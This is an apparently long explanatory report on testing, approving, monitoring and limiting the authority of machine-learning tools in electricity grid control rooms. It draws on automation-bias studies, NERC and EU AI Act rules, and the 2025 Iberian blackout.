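Explanations may not be enough to fix this, because the pilots already had one. The software showed each criterion and highlighted any that an airport failed or barely met. That could explain the factors in the score, but not that traffic was missing from it. The highlights also biased the pilots. A third group of eight pilots saw highlights but no recommendation, and four of them chose Hanover without considering traffic. Red marks for slightly wet runways had put some of them off better airports, even though they considered the runways fine. A list of what the tool leaves out might work better, though the pilots had already been told what it left out.

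Confidence scores could help staff decide which recommendations to check. In the earlier example, checking only the 20 least confident recommendations in a shift would take one hour instead of ten. If those 20 contained 70% of the wrong ones, the check would be worthwhile, but the other 30% would get even less attention than before. Confidence scores are also least reliable when conditions are new. PNNL (2023) found that a few hours of expert review greatly improved a grid tool's confidence scores, doubling their accuracy in some analyses. Such a review takes little enough time to be worth doing, but better scores do not guarantee that people will use them well.

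Asking for the operator's own judgement first has better support. Only two pilots in the recommendation group considered traffic, and both had initially ignored the recommendations to think for themselves. A fourth group had a display of nearby airports throughout the flight, so they could plan ahead, and saw recommendations only after the emergency began. Three of its eight pilots chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with six of the eight who saw recommendations alone. This is encouraging but not firm evidence, because with groups this small, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six.

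Pilots with both kinds of support could check the recommendation against a plan they already had. In a medical emergency, they decided 82 seconds faster on average than pilots with recommendations alone, though this difference too could be due to chance.

How much operators can think through a problem before seeing a machine's recommendation depends on the time available. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) concluded from sessions with TenneT's operators that uncertainty falls and time pressure rises as real time approaches. In their proposed design, operators planning a day ahead would compare several forecasts and test plans against each one. After a sudden line failure, they would choose only the region and the constraints, and the software would search for a single plan. Even that step makes the operator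 think about the problem before seeing an answer. The design still needs a trial in which some of the software's plans are wrong.

### Drills and workload limits

If a tool is wrong 1% of the time and makes 200 recommendations a month, managers get only two chances a month to see whether staff catch its mistakes. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes planting mistakes. In its military example, an AI system's threat analysis contains a range of errors, which staff should find by comparing the analysis with other data. If staff miss too many, commanders might require a checklist or decide that the time saved is not worth the risk.

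Grid operators already train staff in simulators, which are the safest place to practice catching planted errors in a tool's recommendations. An instructor could plant a switching plan based on the previous day's network, or remove a dangerous outage from the tool's list. Removing an outage matters because it tests whether staff look for problems the tool has not flagged.

If staff catch 16 of 20 faults planted in a drill, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. The rate will probably be lower in daily work, because people who know they are in a drill expect mistakes. Spreading a few faults over many ordinary training sessions gives a more realistic figure, but takes longer.

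Drills with the tool switched off address operators' loss of knowledge. Managers should compare each operator's drill results from year to year, because a slow decline will not show while the tool is working.

Limiting operators' workload should help them check a machine's output properly, though no trial of this in a grid control room seems to have been published. The 2003 blackout shows why workload matters. At about 3 p.m., MISO's contingency analysis listed several hundred violations, some of them on FirstEnergy's network. MISO's alarms also registered FirstEnergy's line trips, but staff had to look up which line each alarm referred to, and they missed the trips. Grouping related alarms and naming the line would have reduced the work without hiding anything. Capping the number of alarms would have been riskier, because it might have hidden the one that mattered.

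Too little work can also be a problem. Three of TenneT's operators rated the workload of using GridOptions at zero out of 100, but this does not show how closely they were following the network. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) compared four kinds of support in a simulated chemical plant and found that some measures of operators' behaviour helped predict whether they would respond correctly to an alarm. A more direct test is to blank the screens during a simulator session and ask operators which lines are close to their limits and what would happen if the most heavily loaded one failed.

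## Testing, approving and monitoring a model in the control room

Control room operators cannot catch every mistake a tool makes, so testing before the tool goes live and monitoring afterwards have to provide much of the protection. No grid operator seems to have published a complete procedure for approving a learned model, and ERCOT's April 2026 plan lists mandatory safety checks as a gap. But most of the necessary steps are already in use somewhere on the grid or in other software.

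### Defining the task and its limits

An approval should cover a specific task, because a model that is good enough for one use may be unsafe for another. If a grid operator wants a neural network to make the day-ahead forecast for its evening reliability check, the approval should name that use, exclude others such as dispatch, and state who can override the forecast. It should also name the people who will maintain the model. PJM had to drop an accurate model because it had nobody to maintain it.

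Some buyers will find at this stage that they do not need machine learning. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in seven countries, advises owners to check first whether an established tool would do. (Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment.) Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026), a readiness framework for utilities, attributes most AI project failures to a poor match between business needs and an organisation's capabilities, though its figures come from many industries.

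The definition should also name the most harmful error. CISA gives a fictional example of a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The example lists only one risk, that staff might replace equipment too early. A missed failure would usually be worse, and none of the example's success measures counts missed failures directly.

Next, the buyer sets limits on the model's inputs. For the demand model, these might be temperatures from 0°F to 100°F, a change of no more than 22 degrees in 12 hours, and a weather forecast less than three hours old. If an input falls outside these limits, the system should warn staff and switch to the fallback. PJM's record 12-hour change before Winter Storm Elliott was 22 degrees, so a limit set there would have flagged the storm's 29-degree drop as soon as it appeared in the weather forecast. But such limits mean that the fallback is used on the hardest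 days, when it may be no better than the model, so the buyer has to test both on those days.

### Testing on extremes held out of training

To test a model on a past storm, the developer removes the storm from the training data, along with the days just before and after it, and retrains the model. The test should use the weather forecasts available at the time. Repeating this for each severe storm on record shows how the model handles storms it did not train on. The approver should also withhold one or two storms from the developer, because a developer who tries 20 versions on the same storms will tend to pick a version that happens to suit those storms.

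Even a perfect result on a few storms is limited evidence. If a model has a chance $p$ of failing badly in any one storm, and storms are independent, its chance of passing $n$ of them is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A model that fails in 26% of storms still has a 5% chance of passing ten in a row. To rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, a model would have to pass 59 in a row. Few regions have that many comparable storms on record, so the test is more useful for rejecting unreliable models than for confirming that a model is reliable.

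A European research project called GridData is developing a broader set of tests. *A Test and Validation Framework for Grid Data Analytics* (Kok, van den Brom and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft that includes breaking down past errors by location, season and weather, searching for small input changes that cause large errors, and testing on simulated data, where the right answer is known exactly. Full test reports are due by May 2028.

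The framework's main example is a model that forecasts overloads on local networks up to two days ahead. When staff act on its forecasts, they remove evidence of overloads from its training data, just as replacing risky transformers removes evidence of failures. Suppose a transformer has a limit of 100 MW, and staff cut its load to 95 MW whenever it is heading for 110 MW. The records then contain no load above 100 MW, and a model trained on them may never predict an overload. Kok and colleagues therefore require developers to estimate what the load would have been without the intervention. The test data need the same correction, or the model will score well for predicting 95 MW.

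The example also shows how hard the framework's own requirements are to meet. Kok and colleagues want every relevant scenario in the training data, but they trained the example model on three months of history. Training data from July to September includes no winter. In their preliminary results, two models had similar average errors, but one was better at forecasting the range of possible loads. A buyer who needs to know the chance of an overload would miss this difference by comparing only average errors.

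The last tests before live data should use deliberately broken inputs, such as empty values, yesterday's weather forecast, or a demand reading 1,000 times too large. The model passes if the system rejects the input and warns staff. The empty values that stopped ERCOT's dispatch program might lead a neural network to produce a plausible number, which would be harder to notice.

### Shadow running

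In shadow running, the new model receives live data and produces forecasts alongside the existing one, but nobody uses its output. This exposes problems that a test on tidy historical data cannot, such as late measurements, clock changes and servers that run out of memory. It also gives staff time to learn where the two models' forecasts usually differ.

The trial has to be long enough to distinguish a real improvement from chance. Suppose the new model's daily error is on average 0.2 percentage points smaller than the old model's, and the daily difference has a standard deviation of 1 point. After $n$ days, the standard error of the average difference is $1/\sqrt{n}$ points. The improvement takes 100 days to reach two standard errors, and longer if good and bad days come in runs.

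A hundred-day trial may cover only one season, so an approver can extend it to a year or approve the model only for the seasons it has run in. Even a year will often contain no extreme weather. If severe cold spells arrive at random, once every four years on average, a given year has about a 78% chance of having none. Shadow running therefore cannot replace the test on past storms.

It also works better for forecasts than for recommendations. Except where customers respond to prices, demand will be the same whichever forecast staff use, so engineers can score both forecasts against it. If a switching tool recommends one plan and staff choose another, engineers can't observe what the tool's plan would have done and have to estimate it with an N-1 study.

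Parallel running can continue after approval, with the older model now serving as a check on the new one. Hydro-Québec still runs two conventional models beside its neural networks so that staff can investigate large disagreements. The older models have to be maintained, because comparison with a neglected model produces warnings that staff will learn to ignore.

### Starting with limited influence

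A new forecast can enter service with a cap on how far it may move the old one. If $\hat{y}_{\text{old}}$ and $\hat{y}_{\text{new}}$ are the two forecasts and $L$ is the cap, the grid operator uses

$$\hat{y}=\hat{y}_{\text{old}}+\max\left(-L,\;\min\left(L,\;\hat{y}_{\text{new}}-\hat{y}_{\text{old}}\right)\right)$$

With a cap of 1,000 MW, a new forecast that is 3,000 MW too low can lower a correct old forecast by only 1,000 MW. But the cap also limits good corrections, so if the old forecast is 8,000 MW too low in a storm and the new one is right, the combined forecast is still 7,000 MW too low. When the two forecasts differ by more than the cap, the software should therefore refer both to a person instead of trimming the difference without notice.

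Operators can also limit a model's influence by starting with one zone or one season. Each increase should depend on conditions the approver wrote down beforehand, such as 100 days in service without a miss above 5%. Otherwise, a long quiet period can look like a reason to expand the model's role even if it included no difficult days.

The model's network connections also need limits. CISA recommends sending data from the control network to the model without giving the model a permanent route back in. Staff or a simple checked interface can then transfer the model's forecasts into the scheduling software.

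### Monitoring inputs, outputs and errors

When a state estimator cannot fit the live measurements, it fails to converge, and the energy management system can sound an alarm. But a neural network produces an answer for any set of numbers it receives, so the buyer has to build a separate alarm. It could be triggered, for example, by inputs outside the approved range, a large disagreement with a second model, or a forecast that changes by more than demand plausibly could.

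Kok and colleagues warn that correcting a biased measurement can harm a model trained on the biased data. Suppose a temperature feed has read two degrees too high for years, and the model has learned to forecast demand from those readings. When someone fixes the feed, the model receives temperatures two degrees lower for the same weather. On a hot day at PJM, where each degree adds about 2,600 MW of demand, the forecast would be about 5,200 MW too low. Changes to data feeds therefore need the same review as changes to the model.

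Running the model every day on a fixed set of past cases is another useful check. If the answers change although nobody has retrained the model, something in the software has changed. For a model that screens for dangerous line outages, the set should include several known dangerous cases of different kinds.

Checks on forecast errors come later, because they need the actual demand. Suppose the daily error (actual demand minus forecast) normally averages zero with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1.5%. Over the last five days it has averaged +3%, so demand has been about 3,000 MW above the forecast. If the daily errors are independent, the standard error of a five-day average is

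$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}=\frac{1.5\%}{\sqrt{5}}=0.67\%$$

The average is then about 4.5 standard errors from zero. If the errors are normally distributed, an average at least that far from zero would occur by chance about once in 130,000 five-day periods, so it looks almost certain that the model has drifted.

But errors on successive days are rarely independent. A weather pattern can last all week and put the temperature forecast off in the same direction each day. If the correlation between one day and the next is $\rho$, and the correlation between days $k$ apart is $\rho^k$, the standard error becomes

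$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\rho^k}$$

| Correlation between successive days | Standard error of the five-day average | Distance from zero, in standard errors | Chance of an average this far from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67% | 4.5 | 1 in 130,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.85% | 3.5 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 0.6 | 1.09% | 2.8 | 1 in 175 |
| 0.8 | 1.28% | 2.4 | 1 in 53 |

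At a correlation of 0.6, five days contain about as much information as two independent ones. A monitor that checks the average every day would also exceed this level on about two days in a year with no drift. The standard deviation may also be wrong for the season. If winter errors normally have a standard deviation of 3%, the same result at a correlation of 0.6 is only 1.4 standard errors from zero, which is not unusual.

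The alarm should therefore start an investigation rather than automatic retraining, and a backcast is a good first step. The control room should hold more reserves without waiting for the result, since a shortfall of 3,000 MW is equally dangerous whether it comes from a lasting drift or a bad week.

CISA recommends this kind of monitoring, which it calls statistical process control, with results shown on the screens staff already use. It also warns that false alarms distract operators, so the approver should set limits on both false and missed alarms.

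### Falling back to a simpler method

Staff need to know in advance when to stop using the model, because few people will want to withdraw an expensive tool during a storm. For the demand forecast, the triggers might be an input outside its limits, a missing weather feed, or an error above 4% for three hours in a row. CISA advises owners to set such thresholds and to make sure contracts let them switch off a vendor's AI features.

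A fallback gives little protection if it depends on the same things as the model. A similar-day search that uses the same faulty weather forecast will pick the wrong day. Copying demand from the last comparable day is less accurate in normal conditions but needs no weather forecast, so it can be useful as a last resort. The organisation should record how much less accurate the fallback is and how much extra reserve the organisation needs while using it.

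The switch also has to work, and regular tests can find defects like the one that blocked ERCOT's switch in October 2025. Suppose a hidden fault disables the switch once every two years on average, and staff repair it whenever a test reveals it. The switch will be broken about 21% of the time if staff test it yearly, and about 2% of the time if they test it monthly.

Returning to the model needs its own rule. If the model resumes as soon as the temperature is back within its limits, the forecast may switch repeatedly between two methods during the same cold spell. Waiting until conditions have been normal for a day, and requiring a person to approve the return, would prevent this.

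### Records and incident reviews

After a failure, reviewers need to know which version of the model was running, what inputs it received, what it produced, and what staff did with the result. Version control records every change to the code and who made it. The organisation also has to save each trained version of the model, because retraining can change the model's behaviour without changing the code. CISA adds that logs should identify the AI system separately from human users and other machines.

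The records for a forecast can be small. A seven-day hourly forecast with 50 inputs for each hour uses 8,400 numbers, and saving all of them every hour for a year takes about 0.6 gigabytes. Storage cost is therefore a poor reason not to keep these records, at least for this kind of model.

Yet the expert whom Wilden quoted said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system read and did, or why. This was one person's remark, not a survey result. A commentary in Utility Dive makes a similar complaint about AI tools that sort cybersecurity alerts. In its example, a tool reduces 10,000 events a day to 500 for staff to investigate, and most utilities could not explain to an auditor why it dismissed the other 9,500.

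The complaint combines two problems. Finding out what a system read and did requires good records, which any utility can start keeping. Finding out why it did so is harder, because even a complete copy of a neural network may not reveal a reason that a person can follow. An auditor can still check whether the dismissals were right. If staff find no mistakes in a random sample of 300 of the 9,500, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, which still allows for up to about 95 wrongly dismissed events a day.

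Managers can test their records by picking a past forecast at random and asking someone to reproduce it. If the result differs, the records are incomplete. Language models often include deliberate randomness and may give a different answer to the same request, so managers have to save the original output too.

Reviewers can use the same replay to separate the causes of a failure. They first rerun the model with the inputs it received, then with corrected inputs. If the corrected run is accurate, the fault was in the data. If not, they can run the fallback and the previous version on the same case to see whether either would have done better. Finally, they repeat the scheduling decision with a perfect forecast to check whether the forecast error affected the outcome, since even a large error may not have. PJM's public accounts of Elliott do not include that last step, so the effect of its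 low forecast remains in dispute.

### What the law requires and what is only advice

In the United States, NERC's reliability standards are binding once the federal energy regulator, FERC, approves them, and violations can lead to fines. NERC wrote the standards to cover any technology, so which ones apply to a machine learning model depends only on the job it does.

| NERC standard | Main requirements | Consequence for a learned model |
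|---|---|---|
| TOP-001 | The company running the transmission system must act to keep it reliable and have its live condition assessed at least every 30 minutes. Control room operators must have authority over planned outages of monitoring tools. | Following a model's advice does not transfer responsibility to the vendor. An update that takes an assessment tool offline may need the control room's approval. |
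| TOP-010 | Companies must have a procedure for judging the quality of the analysis behind those assessments, and an alarm for a failed alarm program. | A model that screens outages for the assessment would need a quality check that staff can see. |
| PER-003 and PER-005 | Control room operators must hold certificates and receive training. The company must verify their skills within six months when an important task changes. | A tool that changes how staff do such a task could trigger new training and checks. |
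| EOP-008 | Companies must plan for the loss of a control centre's functions and test the plan every year. | The plan may cover a tool that stops, but not one that keeps running and gives wrong answers. |
| CIP-010 | Companies must authorise and record software changes on important control systems. | A new program leaves a record, but a retrained model stored as a data file may not. |

The alarm rule in TOP-010 addresses the fault that left FirstEnergy's operators without warnings in 2003. None of these standards sets a minimum accuracy for a demand forecast or requires a test on past storms. A company could therefore comply with all of them and still put a poorly tested forecasting model into service.

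The European Union's AI Act is also binding, but its scope is narrower than many buyers may expect. It classes AI systems as high-risk when they are safety components in the supply of electricity. The Act's introduction describes such components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. A learned system that warns of dangerous overloads may fit this description, but a day-ahead demand forecast probably does not.

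The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, automatic logs, human oversight and evidence of accuracy. Kok and colleagues write that the Act may also require an independent body to validate software used to operate the grid. Their own institute, the Dutch measurement laboratory VSL, could fill that role. However, for high-risk systems used to operate the grid, Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024 requires providers to assess their own systems, without an outside body. Buyers who want independent testing will probably have to require it in the contract.

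The Act as adopted set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, called the Digital Omnibus, that would delay them until December 2, 2027 at the latest. Buyers should check the amended text for the date that applies to them. Most systems in service before the start date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a utility should also check whether a planned upgrade would end the exemption.

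The guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary, but it is the most specific of these documents on what to do with a machine learning model. It says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, and it advises against letting AI actively control equipment without a person involved. It also acknowledges that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, so a certificate under one of them may be weak evidence of how a model will perform in a control room.

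### The New York inquiry

On September 17, 2026, New York's utility regulator, the Public Service Commission, opened what *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) calls an audit of AI at electric, gas and water utilities. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, which reprints the story, utilities had 60 days, until mid-November, to submit a list of every use of AI in their operations, along with their policies for managing it.

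The commission plans to compare those policies with widely accepted frameworks for managing AI. Its concerns include invented answers, configuration errors and "functional brittleness". Its examples of how utilities currently use AI include predicting outages and electricity use. According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), utilities will have to report twice a year and state whether each system uses generative AI or an older form of machine learning.

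The order requires utilities to provide information but sets no performance standard. The early reports describe the start of an inquiry, so they are not evidence that New York's utilities use AI badly. A utility can also have an excellent written policy that nobody follows. The commission would learn more by choosing a few systems from each list and asking the utility to reproduce one past output.

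The lists may be hard to compare. The order defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. Taken literally, this definition includes the conventional optimisation programs that have scheduled power plants for decades. One utility might list all of these programs, while another might list only its neural networks. Requiring utilities to state the type of model should help, provided that they all describe conventional software in the same way.

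### Would incident reports reveal a faulty model?

Companies probably don't have to report most model failures. NERC's standard for reporting events, EOP-004, is based on what happened to the grid. Companies must report, for example, that they cut off 100 MW or more of customers in an emergency, or completely lost monitoring or control at a staffed control centre for 30 minutes. A bad forecast is not reportable in itself. ERCOT's 3,000 MW forecast error in October 2025 raised prices but did not cut off any customers, and it became public because staff described it to a committee of the board.

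Even when an event is reported, the account may not identify the kind of software involved. The published accounts of MISO's forecasting errors in Winter Storm Fern, DTN's storm damage forecast in Connecticut and ERCOT's forecast error do not show whether a learned model contributed.

Each of these gaps removes cases from the public record. Suppose learned models cause 100 harmful errors, of which 10 have effects large enough to report. If investigators examine the model in five of those 10 cases, and say in two of the five that it was a learned one, the public record will contain two of the 100 errors. The true proportions are unknown, but with gaps like these, a lack of reported failures is weak evidence that few have occurred.

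The AI Act's reporting duty will close only part of the gap. Providers of high-risk systems must report a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure within two days, once they have established that their system caused it or was reasonably likely to have done so. It is unclear whether a blackout that ends after a few hours counts as irreversible, and near misses do not have to be reported. The duty also applies only if someone traces the event to the model, which requires good logs. Users of high-risk systems must keep those logs for at least six months, but ERCOT has found that some price anomalies go undetected for longer than that.

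Such failures would be much easier to find if existing reports also stated whether a learned model influenced the decision, which version was running, and whether staff had changed its output. Investigators could check this information against lists like New York's. Grid operators could also share how many times they switched to a fallback or found that models disagreed widely, since these near misses will be far more common than blackouts.

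## How much authority to give an automated system

A tool that only advises needs fewer safeguards than one that acts by itself. NERC distinguishes three ways to use AI in a control room. In decision support, the tool supplies information or recommendations, and the operator decides and acts. A co-pilot does part of the work, for example by preparing a switching plan for the operator to approve. Under active control, the software changes the grid without waiting for approval.

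Most machine learning tools in control rooms today are classed as decision support, but they can have more influence than that label suggests. A short-term demand forecast that goes straight into dispatch can change power plants' output without anyone's approval. In October 2025, an ERCOT operator noticed a 3,000 MW forecast error but could not keep it out of dispatch. Whoever approves a tool should therefore classify it by what happens if nobody intervenes.

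### Why relays and governors need no approval

Conventional devices have actively controlled the grid for decades. Engineers can calculate in advance how much a turbine's governor will raise output when frequency drops. At a 500 MW plant with a droop of 5%, the governor adds 50 MW, or 10% of the plant's capacity, when frequency falls by 0.3 Hz (0.5% of 60 Hz). A protective relay has a narrow task, and opening its breaker usually affects only the equipment beside it. If the breaker fails to open, other relays isolate the fault a moment later.

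Remedial action schemes are closer to what a learned controller might do. These automatic systems watch for a particular event, such as the loss of a major line, and respond immediately, for example by disconnecting a distant power plant. Because their effects reach further, under NERC's *PRC-012-2* (2023) the grid must meet its performance requirements even if one component fails when the scheme should act. NERC exempts "limited impact" schemes, which cannot cause or contribute to a cascade or voltage collapse even if they fail or act by mistake.

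Each scheme also needs a new evaluation at least every 60 months. NERC's *PRC-012-2* (2015), an early draft, explains that changes to the network can make a scheme less effective or alter its effect on the grid. That interval would be too long for a learned controller, because any new line may cause a distribution shift.

### The Iberian blackout

On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply, about 31,500 MW according to Digital Substation. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary from the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, lists factors such as oscillations, poor voltage control and plant disconnections, none of which involved machine learning. But the blackout shows how little time people may have to approve an action.

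The voltage was too high. Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment in an alternating current grid without delivering useful energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, while lightly loaded lines produce reactive power and raise the voltage.

Half an hour before the Iberian grid collapsed, power began to oscillate across the network. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) describes how staff damped the oscillations with steps that included reconnecting ten lines and reducing exports to France. These steps left many lines more lightly loaded, so voltage rose. Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. When one reduced its output or disconnected, it absorbed less, which raised the voltage further and caused other plants to disconnect.

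The times below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | A further 928 MW starts to disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
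| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers when frequency falls, worked as designed. But Bialek explains that it raised the voltage further, because the customers it cut off had been absorbing reactive power.

### Reserves and failures at many sites

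Reserves can absorb an error only if it is small enough and of the right kind. Continental Europe sizes its fastest reserves for a sudden loss of 3,000 MW. Spain lost a little over 2,500 MW of generation in the 78 seconds up to 12:33:18, according to Power Magazine. The reserves should have been large enough to cover that loss, but extra power does not stop high voltage from disconnecting plants. More inertia from spinning machines would not have prevented the collapse either. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the expert panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step even with much higher inertia.

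A grid operator can limit the size of a learned controller's errors with a fixed cap enforced outside the model. If the cap lets the controller change a battery's output by at most 100 MW, no single error can exceed 100 MW. A similar cap is much harder to set for an agent that switches lines, because opening one switch can redirect power across a whole region.

The N-1 rule covers the loss of one component, but a model that runs at many sites can fail at all of them at once. Suppose ten sites each fail 1% of the time, and the grid can cope with two failed sites but not three. If the sites fail independently, the chance that at least three are down is

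$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{10}{k}(0.01)^k(0.99)^{10-k}\approx 0.011\%$$

That is about one hour a year. If all ten always fail together, the chance is 1%, or 88 hours a year.

Engineers call the failure of several units from one cause a common-mode failure. They often describe it with a beta factor, the share of each unit's failures that affect all the units at once. Even a small share makes a large difference:

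| Share of failures common to all ten sites | Average number of sites down | Hours a year with three or more down |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 9.5 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 88 |

A test at a single site would give the same 1% failure rate in every row, so it cannot reveal this risk.

Conventional equipment has common-mode failures too. In Spain, some plants had overvoltage protection set to trip below the required level, so one rise in voltage could disconnect many of them. Data from two manufacturers also showed rooftop solar systems tripping as the transmission voltage rose.

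Learned controllers are especially prone to failing together, because copies of a model make the same mistake on the same input and a vendor can update them all on the same night. The firmware update that cut the Hornsdale battery's frequency response to 46% would have been much more dangerous if it had reached ten batteries.

One remedy is to treat all copies of a model as a single component in N-1 studies and calculate the effect of all of them taking the worst action they are allowed to take at once. A 200 MW battery that switches from full discharge to full charge changes the balance of supply and demand by 400 MW. If the grid can withstand a sudden loss of 2,000 MW, no more than five such batteries should run the same version. Using different models and staggering updates also helps, although models trained on the same data may share weaknesses.

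### Protection with its own measurements

A relay is a good check on a faulty controller because it takes its own measurements. A safety filter that uses the same network data as the model it checks gives much less protection. If the data show a disconnected line as in service, as happened at MISO in 2003, the model may output a dangerous action and the filter may let it through.

Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's proposed actions is dangerous, and the filter misses one dangerous action in 100. If these errors are independent, one proposal in 100,000 is a dangerous action that gets through. But if 10% of the dangerous proposals come from bad data that also cause the filter to miss them, the rate rises to about one in 9,200. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors, such as separate voltage or temperature readings.

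Even with separate measurements, a protective action can harm the rest of the grid. In Spain, relays and inverters disconnected plants because local voltage was high, although the transmission voltage was initially below its 435 kV limit. Each disconnection worsened the voltage problem for the remaining plants.

An emergency stop for learned controllers could itself cause a sudden loss of supply. If one alarm stops ten batteries that are each supplying 200 MW, the grid loses 2,000 MW at once. In most cases, the stop would be safer if it switched each battery to a simple fixed rule, such as a governor's response to frequency, and shut the battery down only if the equipment itself was in danger.

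### When people have time to approve

During the blackout in Spain, 84 seconds passed between the start of the rapid voltage rise and the loss of the last link to France, so an operator who needed three minutes to check a recommendation would have finished too late to act on it.

Spain could have lowered the voltage with shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. About 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32 p.m. Staff had to connect the rest by hand and ran out of time. They had disconnected some of the reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations pushed the voltage down.

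According to Power Magazine, the expert panel recommended automatic control of shunt reactors. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes a weaker recommendation, to analyse the approaches in detail and consider a common European one. Either way, a fixed rule could connect a reactor when the voltage stays above a threshold for a few seconds, so the need for speed is an argument for automation but not necessarily for machine learning.

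Staff did have time to think in the half hour before the collapse. They controlled the oscillations, but their actions raised the voltage. A decision-support tool with no authority to act might have helped by predicting this side effect. The panel's simulations also show that larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade, so preparation can sometimes remove the need for a fast decision.

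### The dispute over operator discretion

PJM and NERC want operators to still make the final decision. Khan, PJM's chief strategy officer, wrote in October 2026 that operator discretion is "more important than ever", and that better tools would give operators more time and the right data. The best argument for this is that people can recognise a situation the designers did not plan for, as PJM's operators did before Winter Storm Elliott. An operator can also phone a neighbouring control room to check whether a strange reading is real, and can answer for the decision afterwards.

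The first argument for more automation is speed. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026) reports that large customers have cut their demand within seconds, which leaves operators almost no time to respond. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* describes the same problem with data centres and other large sites. The grid is also becoming more complex. ERCOT manages about 1,250 generating units, lists workforce constraints among the industry's problems, and expects AI-driven automation to reduce manual errors. People also make serious mistakes, such as forgetting to switch a state estimator back on.

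ERCOT supports automation but doubts that language models are reliable enough for critical applications, which would include agents that operate equipment. But Khan warned that "caution cannot be paralysis".

When decisions must be made within seconds, operators can set the rules in advance. They already do this with governors, choosing the droop setting without approving each response. Staff could also set the limits within which a battery controller may act. Because a person cannot realistically make such decisions in time, a learned controller has to outperform a conventional automatic controller.

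The harder cases are decisions that take minutes, such as relieving an overloaded line. People have time to check these, but checking takes up staff time and may become careless through automation bias. For now, the case for keeping human approval is stronger, because even the best switching agents failed many simulated scenarios and existing tools leave out dangers such as short-circuit currents. Staff shortages are a good reason to automate the preparation of plans, which saves much of the work while leaving the decision to people.

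### Evidence for each increase in authority

A decision-support tool should first pass the approval procedure for its task. Before it becomes a co-pilot, drills with planted errors should show that operators catch its mistakes in the time they normally have. Operators should also be able to reverse its actions quickly. If they approve nearly every wrong plan in a drill, the tool is already close to having active control, whatever its official mode.

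A good track record is weak evidence that a system should be given active control. To be 95% confident that a controller makes a dangerous error less than once in 10,000 actions, whoever approves it needs to see about 30,000 independent actions without one. A controller that acts every five minutes reaches that number in 104 days, but there may be no storm in that time. One that acts only when a major line fails, say twice a year, would need 15,000 years.

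Whoever approves an automated controller should rely mainly on limiting the harm it can do, as NERC does for remedial action schemes. The grid should be able to withstand every copy of the model taking its worst permitted action at once, and every copy failing to act. Protection systems should use their own measurements and leave each site in a state that helps the grid. The controller should beat a conventional one on the same difficult cases, and engineers should re-evaluate it after any significant change to the model or the network.

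A battery controller with a tight cap on its output could meet these conditions fairly soon. Meeting them would be much harder for an agent that switches transmission lines across a region, because its worst permitted action is harder to calculate and could do far more harm. An automated system should also have less authority when grid conditions move outside the range it was tested on. A tool for slower decisions can go back to giving advice, but a fast controller needs a fixed rule to take over.

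### Water, transport and telecoms

CISA and its partners wrote their guidance for all critical infrastructure, including dams, wastewater plants and traffic control. They warn that under active AI control, problems can escalate before operators notice, and that linking automated actions more tightly can increase the risk of cascading failures. The calculations for shared models and data apply in all of these sectors, but the time available and the safest response to a fault differ from one sector to another.

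A water utility with 12 hours of supply in its tanks can often stop its pumps while somebody investigates. It has less time to correct a chemical dosing error, because contaminated water may already be on its way to customers. A separate sensor should therefore be able to stop the dosing pump. Traffic signals can return to fixed timings and a train can usually stop, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight. A telecoms company can send one software update to thousands of devices, so common-mode failure is a particular danger and staged updates are especially useful.

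A fallback in one sector may also depend on another sector. The Iberian blackout disrupted railways, traffic signals and telecommunications, and voice communication failures at local network companies and power plants slowed the recovery. The expert panel recommended that grid operators and important plants be able to communicate for at least 24 hours without relying on public networks. A water company that plans to phone staff at its pumping stations when its control software fails should check whether the phones would still work in a blackout.
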